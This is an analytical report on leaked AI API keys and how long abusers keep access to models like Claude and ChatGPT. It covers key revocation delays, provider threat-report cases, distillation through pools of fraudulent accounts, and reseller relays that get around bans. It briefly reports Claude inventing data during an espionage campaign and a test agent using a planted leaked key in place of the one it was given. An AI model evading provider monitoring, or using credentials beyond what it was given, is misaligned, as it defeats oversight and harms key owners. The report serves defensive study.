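### How many old keys still work

Larger counts from public code also suggest that leaked keys often keep working for years, though these counts come from companies that sell leak detection. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian retested secrets, which include passwords as well as keys, that it had found in public GitHub code in earlier years and confirmed as working. Of those from 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026, as did 66% of those from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025.

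A year earlier, GitGuardian had found that nearly 70% of the 2022 group still worked, so fewer than one in ten of those working keys stopped working during the following year. By contrast, 23% of the 2025 group had already stopped working by January 2026. Owners apparently tend to revoke a key fairly soon or leave it for years. The comparison is rough because the groups may contain different kinds of secrets.

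GitGuardian also counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. These include 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and credentials for tools that companies build around AI models, such as search and storage. The count covers only secrets that GitGuardian's detectors recognised in public GitHub commits (recorded changes to code), so it leaves out private code, web pages and other code-sharing sites.

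*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls GitGuardian's figures for 2024 a vendor's measurement and points out that finding a secret doesn't establish that it worked or that anyone abused it. The same applies to the 1.3 million AI secrets. Multiplying that number by 64% would also be a mistake, because the retest covered secrets of all kinds, and only those that had worked when GitGuardian found them.

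Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) counts only credentials that still work. The company searched a snapshot of 224 million public GitHub repositories assembled to train AI models, and in July 2026 it tested the credentials it found. The median working credential had been public for 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. The snapshot ended in August 2025, so every credential counted had already gone almost a year without being revoked, which pushes the median up.

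Keys also leak on code-sharing sites other than GitHub. A scan of 7.25 million public repositories on Gitee found working keys for DeepSeek and OpenAI, according to The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026). Even AI developers can be slow to act on their own leaked keys. A key to internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stayed public for two months, according to Krebs on Security's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025).

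### Automatic revocation

Providers can revoke a leaked key sooner if software recognises it and alerts them, as GitHub's scans do for Anthropic. Recognising keys is fairly easy because many providers give them a distinctive format, which GitHub's partner companies supply for the scans. According to GitHub's *About secret scanning*, a scan runs whenever someone makes a repository public or changes a public one, and the partner decides whether to revoke a leaked key, issue a new one or contact the owner.

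OpenAI joined this scheme in June 2021 and Anthropic joined in 2024. GitHub (2021) said OpenAI would automatically disable the keys it received and the whole process would take "just a few seconds". If that is accurate, OpenAI disables a key well within the nine minutes that Entro's fastest visitor took. Neither company seems to have published figures on how quickly this works in practice.

Google offers "fast-acting leaked key enforcement" for auth keys, its newer type of key for the Gemini models, but doesn't say how fast it is. Other partners may promise less. When the email service Resend joined as a partner in July 2026, GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) said that Resend would take "appropriate action", which might mean revoking a key or only notifying the account's administrators.

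GitHub also tries to prevent leaks through push protection, which blocks new code that contains a recognisable key. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which recognisable credentials reach public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials in Truffle Security's count have a format that push protection doesn't recognise. Just under 200,000 of them entered public code after GitHub turned the feature on by default.

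Many leaked keys never appear in public source code. Developers often keep a key in a private settings file, and the software that prepares a website for publication then copies the key into a bundle, a large script that every visitor's browser downloads. Demir and colleagues found that 62% of the exposures in JavaScript files occurred in such bundles. A scan of the source code would miss these keys. OpenAI says it disables keys that it detects anywhere on the public internet, but it missed the 181 working OpenAI keys found on public pages.

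Outsiders can also find and report leaked keys. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a tool that searches websites and reports the keys it finds to Google, OpenAI and Stripe. Consumer Reports says other major issuers make such reports harder to submit.

Some leaks can't be found through GitHub or a web search. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises an experiment in which the security company Dragos submitted about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The prompts contained tripwire AWS credentials, which third parties later used. A developer who pastes a key into a chatbot may therefore leak it without publishing anything.

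A provider also has to accept that a reported key is a problem. Google long told customers that keys for services such as Maps were safe to show on a public page because they only identified the customer's project. But if someone later enabled Gemini in that project, anyone with the key could run the model at the customer's expense. Truffle Security reported 2,863 such keys to Google on 21 November 2025. Google replied four days later that the system was meant to work this way, but reconsidered after the researchers sent it examples from its own sites. It had begun restricting the exposed keys by 12 December, three weeks after the report.

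Fixing the underlying problem took longer. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), the Gemini API began to reject unrestricted older keys on 19 June 2026. Google planned to reject all keys of the older type by September and require auth keys instead.

### How fast a cut-off takes effect

After someone decides to revoke a key, the provider still has to stop all its servers from accepting it. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, a study for the security company Aikido, measured how long this takes. In each of ten trials, he deleted a Google key and then sent three to five requests a second until none succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of around 16.

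The deletion reached some of Google's servers later than others, so access ended unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google told Leon that it would not fix the delay, which he understood it to consider a known property of the system. Yet the newer Gemini keys stopped working after about one minute, and keys for service accounts, which Google provides for software, stopped after about five seconds. If Google has completed its planned switch to the newer keys, the delay for Gemini should now be about a minute. Comparable measurements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's keys would be easy to make but don't appear to exist.

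*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, November 2026) tested in a laboratory what happens when an alert triggers the cut-off directly. Ghifiardi built a mock database service and placed next to it a fake login that no honest user had any reason to touch. When an attacker used the fake login, the system blocked that attacker's requests for 15 minutes. The attacker held a valid key to the database, but the service refused it within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests in the meantime.

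This design blocks one user of a key without disabling the key for everyone. That would suit stolen keys because the owner could keep working, but it requires a reliable way to tell the owner from the thief. Ghifiardi warns that blocking by internet address could also shut out honest users who share it.

The 303-millisecond figure comes from a single run, and an earlier version of the system took 266 milliseconds. The study used one simulated service and two small AI models as attackers. Its bait gave unusually clear evidence of abuse. A provider that can see only a customer's ordinary traffic would need much longer to recognise an abuser.

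In another run, the system wrongly cut off a legitimate AI agent on evidence that seemed clear. Ghifiardi had given the agent the correct key in its instructions, but it found a planted key that looked leaked and used that one instead. A legitimate agent in a different run saw the planted key and ignored it. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but a provider that automatically bans anyone who uses a planted key would sometimes ban a legitimate customer whose software used a key it happened to find.

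Ghifiardi also compared cutting off attackers with closing the leak. The AI attacker stole the protected records in all 20 sessions where the service leaked its real key, and in none of the 20 where the leak was closed. In another 20 sessions, the service closed the leak and also used a planted key and automatic blocking. This cut off the attacker in 19 sessions, but closing the leak alone had already prevented the thefts.

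### Where the delay comes from

Most of the time that a leaked key stays usable passes before someone notices the leak and decides to revoke the key. Even Google's slowest keys stop working within half an hour of deletion, but more than half of the keys that Demir and colleagues tracked still worked almost six months after the researchers tried to warn the owners. GitGuardian's *Claude API Key* describes how a customer's own software can look up a leaked Claude key and deactivate it without waiting for a person to log in.

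The technical delay matters more when software detects the leak and decides to revoke the key. An owner who deleted an older Google key within seconds of leaking it could still have been too late, because such keys kept working for a median of 16 minutes after deletion, about as long as Entro's visitors took to arrive.

Public leaks are also the easiest case for a provider, which can revoke the key without judging how it has been used, because anyone could have copied it. If an intruder takes a key from a company's private systems, the provider has to judge how the key is being used, so the few seconds that GitHub quotes are a poor guide to how quickly the provider will stop the thief.

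Short-lived credentials avoid some of this difficulty because they expire whether or not anyone notices a theft. Unit 42 advises companies to replace long-term keys with short-term tokens, and Demir and colleagues want providers to make short-lived credentials and automatic replacement the default. GitGuardian reports that long-lived secrets account for 60% of the breaches of security policy it recorded.

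The benefit depends on how long a key lasts. Anthropic suggests replacing keys regularly, for example every 90 days. A key that leaks at a random point in that period has 45 days left on average, and a thief who finds it within minutes can use it for nearly all of that time. A token that lasts one hour has 30 minutes left on average, so a thief who needs 17 minutes to find it would often be able to use it, but only briefly.

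Either schedule would have disabled most of the forgotten keys that had sat on web pages for a year, but neither would stop an intruder who controls the computer that requests new tokens. A spending limit may do more against such an intruder, because it caps the bill even if nobody has noticed the theft.

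## What case reports show about how long abusers kept access

Outsiders can test whether a leaked key still works, but only the provider can see when someone began to abuse it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports on selected cases of misuse and how they responded. The reports describe the abusers and their projects in detail, but they seldom give the dates needed to work out how long the abusers kept access.

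### Two campaigns on stolen keys

The criminals who used one customer's key for roughly three weeks were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. Anthropic found that when these criminals came across a victim's keys for AI services, they moved their work onto those keys. Besides attacking the French retail chain and the identity platform, they used the three-week key to continue an attack on a nonprofit they had already broken into. One of them also used it to develop an online shop for stolen payment card records.

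Anthropic banned accounts linked to the group and contacted victims. But it doesn't say when it recognised the theft, or whether the three weeks ended because someone revoked the key or because the thieves stopped using it. If they stopped using it, they could have had access for longer.

The second campaign ran for a month in the spring of 2026, entirely on stolen keys. A single French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14. From one platform for managing political campaigns, the hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from other sources and published a dark-web search service where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted movement.

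Anthropic says it disrupted this campaign too, but doesn't say when or how it detected the campaign. The month is also harder to interpret than the three weeks because the hacktivist had several stolen keys, each of which might have lasted the whole month or only a few days.

### Breaches that took only hours

Some of the extortion group's breaches were far shorter than either campaign. In one, the attackers used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they copied sign-in tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic puts the fastest breaches in its cases at two to three hours.

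Three weeks contain 168 three-hour periods, so revoking the key after one week instead of three would still have left time for dozens of breaches. By the earlier formula for the chance of finishing before a cut-off, half of all three-hour jobs would fail only if the average access time fell to about four hours. Anthropic doesn't say whether the fastest breaches used the three-week key, so the two figures may describe different parts of the operation.

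The comparison also makes the provider's task look slightly harder than it is. The three hours began when the attackers first used the stolen credential, but they may have been using Claude to prepare before then. A provider that recognised the preparation would have had longer to act.

A ban that comes too late for the first victim can still protect later ones. If the hacktivist had attacked the 42 organisations at an even pace over the month, a ban after one week would have spared about three quarters of them. Protecting later victims is probably the main benefit of a ban in a long campaign, but it depends on the abuser not finding another key.

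### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the case with the clearest timeline. A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

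Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated for the next ten days, banning accounts as it found them. It gives no start date, so how long detection took is unknown, even though this is the case Anthropic has described most fully. It says only that the group avoided notice for long enough to launch the campaign and that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

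Anthropic took up to ten days to respond to the campaign as a whole, but it may have responded to individual accounts much faster. An account it found on the ninth day had stayed open for nine days after Anthropic learned of the campaign, but Anthropic may have closed it within minutes of finding it. Measured for each account, most of the ten days would count as detection time rather than response time.

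This group could do a lot in ten days. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, with two to ten minutes of human attention. In another, it spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting the contents, with five to twenty minutes of human attention. But Claude also slowed the group down by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing data, so people had to check its results.

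The bans could not undo the successful intrusions. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to victims' systems to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted. Those teams might not have needed Claude. Anthropic's warnings to the affected organisations may have mattered more than the bans, because only the organisations could remove the intruders from their systems.

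### The dates in other cases

OpenAI's cases have similar gaps. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), its threat report for February 2026, dates something the abuser did in a few cases but does not date any of the bans. The table below combines these cases with Anthropic's and with an operation covered in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A dash means the provider's description of the case gives no date, and "by" or "or later" marks a limit inferred from the period a threat report covers or its publication date.

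| Case | Model | Earliest known use | Provider noticed | Access ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, disclosed August 2025 | Claude | – | June 2025 | – |
| Chinese espionage campaign | Claude | – | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days |
| French-run network of fake news sites | Claude | Mid-2025, when the sites were registered | September 2025, or later | December 2025 or later |
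| Editor for Russian state media in Moldova | Claude | Apparently before 28 September 2025 | – | December 2025 or later |
| Extortion group's stolen key | Claude | –, but used for about three weeks | – | – |
| Hacktivist with stolen keys | Claude | Spring 2026, for a month | – | – |
| Dating apps with AI personas | Claude | April 2026 or earlier, for at least two weeks | – | – |
| Virus research through a resale platform | Claude | – | May 2026 | Accounts banned in May 2026, but access continued |
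| Bird flu research | Claude | –, but used for several weeks | May 2026 | – |
| Two toxin research projects | Claude | – | – | May 2026 |
| Software for a Russian drone swarm | Claude | Mid-May 2026 | – | By August 2026 |
| Commercial surveillance platform | Claude | – | – | June 2026 |
| Russian content farm | ChatGPT | August 2025 or earlier | – | By February 2026 |
| User linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT | Mid-October 2025 or earlier | – | By February 2026 |
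| Comment campaign in Argentina | ChatGPT | 26 October 2025 or earlier | – | By February 2026 |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | ChatGPT | –, but active in May 2026 | – | By October 2026 |

None of the 16 rows has all three of an exact start, a moment of recognition and an end, so none gives a full detection time. Only the espionage campaign and the virus research have dates for both recognition and bans. In the virus case, both fell in May 2026, so the first bans came within a month of recognition. But the platform's operator was back within days, and its users kept reaching Claude through Anthropic's partners with zero data retention.

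Some of the incomplete rows still put limits on how long access lasted. The Russian drone developers began their project in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had banned them by the end of August, so they had access for at most three and a half months. The former editor of a Russian state outlet in Moldova spread false claims about the country's president before the election of 28 September 2025. If that work used Claude, as Anthropic's description suggests, the account stayed open for at least two months after the election.

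The user linked to Chinese law enforcement still had access to ChatGPT about two weeks after making an openly abusive request. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister, and it refused. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what OpenAI says was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had noticed the user by then, or whether it left the account open to learn more. The user's later requests revealed a lot about the wider programme of harassment and propaganda.

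### Influence operations with few readers

Providers make their strongest case for early bans with influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. A social media company usually notices an operation after its posts are circulating. Anthropic argues that it can often act sooner because it may see the operators planning the campaign and writing the material.

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine operations and rates eight of them, with one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. OpenAI disclosed a Chinese-origin campaign against American data centres in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) and found no evidence of meaningful breakout.

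These ratings fit the claim that bans came early, but low readership could also explain them. Anthropic says it disrupted the French-run network before it could build a real audience, but by then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. Most of what Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers, and the operators' failure to attract them probably limited the harm more than the timing of the ban did.

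The campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT, and it also reached hardly anyone. The most-viewed of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views by late November, and most of its posts on other sites had no engagement. Social media companies had also removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, according to the user's own report. An influence operation can therefore fail without any AI provider cutting off its access, so low readership is weak evidence that a ban worked.

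Distribution seems to matter more. A Russian content farm used ChatGPT to produce seven posts from one prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. One post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

Operations that already have an outlet can reach the public before they are banned. Anthropic's Category Four case was a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station. OpenAI put two of its February cases at the low end of Category Four because news sites in Argentina and several African countries had published the operators' articles. In October 2026, OpenAI announced its first ban of a Category Five operation, the Russian front organisation in Latin America, according to Bot Mutiny.

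*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what this organisation published was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Losing ChatGPT would not have stopped those employees from writing. An Iranian operation that OpenAI banned at the same time used fake journalists to spread its message.

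It is easier to credit an early ban with disrupting an operation when the operators hadn't finished building their tools. Anthropic closed the account behind the commercial surveillance platform in June 2026, during the project's pilot stage. The developers, apparently working for an Israeli-Singaporean company, were sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning. Anthropic found no evidence that they had used the later stages of the company's surveillance method, which journalists had described in 2023. But the ban may only have delayed the project, since Anthropic can't see what the developers did next.

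### What a ban interrupted

A ban is most disruptive when the abuser needs the model every day. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of over 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages, or almost 170,000 a day. Stopping such a scheme even a day earlier would matter, unless the company could quickly switch to another account or model. In August 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

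The ban achieved much less in Mali, where a consultant had used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers the country's three mobile networks, with roughly 25 million SIM cards, and can produce a dossier on any phone number. It runs on the agency's own computers with a local AI model. Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant stopped the design work but did not affect the platform already in use.

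A weapons group in northern Yemen lost more when it was banned. It had been using Claude to write guidance software, and when a test rocket apparently failed, it came back to Claude within hours to find out why. The ban ended that help, but the group had already built a set of simulation tools that worked without Claude.

Anthropic says that in its weapons cases "disrupted" means it banned every account it could link to the group, "which shut down the whole operation". The claim about the whole operation seems too strong for the Yemeni case, because Anthropic can establish that the accounts no longer work but has much less information about whether the engineers stopped.

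Even an influence operation can leave behind work that takes effect after a ban. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 false news stories, and his software could schedule videos to appear on YouTube a month later. Any videos still scheduled when Anthropic banned him would presumably have appeared unless YouTube removed them. The obvious remedy is to alert the platforms, and Anthropic shared its findings with those that carried the material.

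### How the cases came to light

The virus research case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request alone might have come from a civilian scientist, but the application placed the work at a military research institute. People at Anthropic therefore investigated further and found a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer its models.

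Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations it reported through its own work. It credits "internal detections" for two and investigations for the other five, but does not say whether software prompted those investigations. The remaining two began with tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, helped Anthropic find the radio operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI supplied the other tip, about people in Kenya who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban.

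The source of a tip probably affects how late it comes. Two cases are consistent with this, though they can't prove it. All Eyes on Wagner could study the radio station because it was already broadcasting, and that operation had the highest rating for reach. OpenAI, like Anthropic, can see material before publication, and the Kenyan operation was the only one in the lowest category.

OpenAI has benefited from tips too. After a lead from Meta, the owner of Facebook, it began investigating a Russian operation that placed articles on African news sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that one of Anthropic's public reports let OpenAI connect an operation on Claude to people it had banned from ChatGPT the year before. So a published case can help another provider recognise an abuser who has changed models.

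### A study of 832 banned accounts

Case reports cover a small part of what providers investigate. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found them. The researchers chose these from a larger number of banned accounts because they had enough detail to classify the activity under MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

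The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which added together the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more serious work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

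The increase could mean that Anthropic got better at finding dangerous users, that such users became more common, or both. It is little help in judging how quickly Anthropic banned them. In the second half of the year, more users asked for help with work inside networks they had apparently already entered, so Anthropic was evidently not banning all of them while they were still preparing to break in.

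About 69% of the banned users in the study had the model help develop tools for attacks, mostly malicious software, while 6.5% used it to move from system to system inside a victim's network. Users moving through a network need the model during the attack itself, so cutting off their access quickly could do more to stop them. Their risk scores averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

Guru and colleagues don't report how long abusers kept access, or when each account was opened, first used for abuse and closed by Anthropic. They also use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, so someone with ten accounts might count as ten people. If each account lasted three days, that person could have had a month of access.

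### Why the cases give no typical detection time

Threat reports cover only abusers the provider caught. An abuser who has gone unnoticed for a year appears in none of them, so the reported cases may leave out the longest access times. By itself, this omission would make detection look faster than it is.

The choice of cases biases the evidence in the other direction. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel. A month-long campaign with 42 targets would almost certainly qualify, but a user banned automatically after three requests is unlikely to. The study of 832 accounts has a milder version of the same problem, because an account closed immediately would often leave too little activity to classify.

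Published cases can be misleading about how long abusers typically keep access. Suppose a provider catches 100 abusers, 90 within an hour and ten after a month. The median access time is under an hour, but a threat report on the ten largest campaigns would suggest a month if those were the ten caught late. If another 150 abusers go unnoticed, the typical abuser never loses access, but the report would still describe the same ten cases.

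In one search that depended less on which cases were notable, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions. It found about 35 biology research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. This kind of search can find users who never triggered an investigation, but it misses anyone whose institution Anthropic can't identify. Anthropic also doesn't say how long the researchers on these projects had been using Claude.

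Start dates may be missing because the provider doesn't know them. A thief's first requests can be hard to distinguish from those of the key's owner. If the provider deletes traffic after 30 days, it may no longer have the beginning of a longer campaign. If the customer has zero data retention, the provider never stored the requests. Some published periods cover only the days the provider examined. Examples may include the two weeks of dating app messages and the 10 to 20 days over which Anthropic counted requests in several distillation campaigns.

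Providers also leave out details deliberately. In its biology cases, Anthropic withholds the institutions, countries, and specific agents and techniques. It explains that identifying the people involved or their laboratories could put them at risk, and that they are working scientists who it doesn't claim meant harm. Guru and colleagues anonymised their data so that nobody could identify the users. For the dating apps, Anthropic gave some details to Apple and Google instead of publishing them.

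These are good reasons to withhold names and methods, but they don't explain the missing dates. Anthropic has published some hackers' aliases and server addresses, which reveal much more about a particular person than a date does. An exact detection date could help abusers work out which action exposed them, although Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason. The date of the ban is less sensitive, since the abuser already knows when the account stopped working.

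## Replacement accounts and resold access

How soon one account is banned matters little to an abuser with thousands of others. Illicit distillation is the clearest example, because copying a model takes far more exchanges (requests and their responses) than one account could make without standing out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

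Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used access resellers, which sell use of a provider's model without permission. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax still had enough working accounts to move nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

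### Alibaba's two pools

In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Operators affiliated with Alibaba, the technology company that develops the Qwen models, ran the largest. They collected Claude's written-out reasoning and used it to train Qwen.

The operators had two main pools of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, but this evidently did not end the campaign, because the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Anthropic does not say when it banned the first pool or how long the move took. It counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

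An earlier count suggests the campaign grew after Anthropic had recognised it. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to two US senators on 10 June about 28.8 million exchanges from about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day. Even if all 28.8 million were in May or later, the September total leaves at least 122 million for the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either the traffic more than tripled, or Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed.

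Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the letter for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. (Anthropic accused SenseTime too in September.) The White House had made similar accusations in April, and the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

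None of these replies deals with the account counts, which only Anthropic can check. The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA supported the broader accusation in a September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Alibaba is one of the six. The agencies may have relied partly on the providers' own data, so the advisory is not fully independent confirmation.

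### Few requests per account

With a large pool, an operator can keep each account's activity low. Dividing the published exchanges by the number of accounts and days gives these averages:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
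| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 45 days | About 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

An account that makes 860 exchanges a day averages about one every 100 seconds around the clock. A provider could notice that from volume alone, although an honest customer whose software runs overnight might look similar. An account that makes six a day is probably less active than many ordinary users, so a volume limit strict enough to catch it would also catch a large share of honest customers.

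Moonshot's accounts may have handled more requests than this average suggests. The 300,000 requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi models while Moonshot passed their requests to Claude. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, or about 250,000 a day, so the ten-day figure covers only part of its traffic. The accounts may also have served the network's other customers.

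Low volume also leaves a pool with a lot of spare capacity. The 30,000 requests a day that Moonshot passed on would fit on 35 accounts if each handled as many as an Alibaba account did at the peak. The network could have lost 99% of its 5,380 accounts and still carried these requests, provided Anthropic didn't notice the higher volume on the remaining accounts.

A provider has a better chance if it looks for what the accounts have in common. In the DeepSeek campaign it reported in February, Anthropic saw identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Distillation is unusually easy to recognise this way because it requires huge numbers of similar requests. Someone who wants help with one dangerous project might send only a few dozen, which gives the provider much less to compare.

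### How a pool protects its customers

A reseller issues each customer one of its own keys and forwards the customer's requests to the provider through whichever accounts still work. If the provider bans one account, the reseller uses another, and the customer may notice at most a failed request. The customer's re-entry time is then close to zero, even if the reseller needs days to replace the account.

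Customers also share the cost of replacing banned accounts. In the earlier example, an abuser whose $40 accounts each lasted an hour had to spend $960 a day for continuous access. If 20 customers share those accounts, each pays $48 a day.

The provider can't easily tell a reseller's customers apart. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, explains that the provider sees only the relay, the reseller's server that passes the requests on. One account's history therefore mixes requests from several people, and a person's requests may be spread across many accounts. This undermines detectors that judge a user's whole history, because they assume that each account belongs to one user.

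A ban on a pooled account also cuts off people who did nothing dangerous, many of them developers looking for a cheaper service. They may have broken the provider's rules by buying resold access, but they lose it because of another user's requests. The people whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed to Claude hadn't chosen to use Claude. One of them, whom Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. Anthropic could see the footage, but the user had no Anthropic account to close.

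A provider can sometimes stop misuse it hasn't recognised in pooled accounts, because their fraudulent registration is already a reason for a ban. The company behind the dating apps with AI personas got its access through resellers in China, and Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often shut down accounts of this kind.

### Who buys resold access

The security company Team Cymru searched the internet for relays serving users in China. Markovic reports that it confirmed 10,867 in eight days and later found more than 80,000. These are counts of servers, so the number of resellers could be much smaller. Most of the relays run software that anyone can download, and some probably serve only a hobbyist and a few friends. Others are busier, such as a group of 304 relays that more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to, or about 13 addresses per relay.

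Some resellers operate openly. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude. The identity-security company Okta found smaller sellers advertising in English on criminal forums and messaging services. One had 881 registered users, a figure its operators had exposed by mistake, and another had fewer than 1,000. At the high end, Unit 42 says resellers can generate tens of millions of requests a day.

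*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), an investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that resellers' customers include professors, students, hobbyists, companies and developers who build the access into their own products. Some are smaller resellers, so a request may pass through two businesses before it reaches the provider.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an academic audit, supports this picture of ordinary demand. It examined software that researchers published with papers at two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one "shadow API", the researchers' term for an unofficial service that resells access without saying how it obtains that access. Zhang and colleagues then traced these services to other projects and identified 17 of them in 187 papers.

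Nobody seems to have measured what share of resellers' customers are abusers. The share is probably small, because many people only want cheap help with programming. These ordinary customers make the abusers harder to find, and they give resellers a steady income even without sales to abusers.

### What resold access costs

Resold access is usually much cheaper than the official service. Lenhard (2026) compared 49 resellers in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*. One package cost 425 yuan, or roughly $60, for usage officially priced at $3,333. A Chinese participant in *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes finding dozens of sellers through an ordinary shopping site.

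| Source | What it covers | Resale price as a share of the official price |
|---|---|---|
| Lenhard | Median prices at the ten cheapest of 49 resellers | 2–6% |
| Okta | One seller's rates for Claude | 5–15% |
| Okta | Advertised discounts on subscriptions | 10–30% |
| Qian | Usual price of resold Claude access in China | 10–30% |
| LessWrong participant | Sellers on a Chinese shopping site | 10–20% |

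A reseller can offer a 90% discount without stealing access. Providers sell monthly subscriptions for much less than the same usage would cost through the API, so a reseller can divide one subscription among several people. Other resellers use free credit or discounts meant for students and companies. Qian couldn't establish how much of the supply comes from theft.

Stolen access is available. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes data taken from 5,871 infected computers and released on a messaging service in August 2026. The data contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys.

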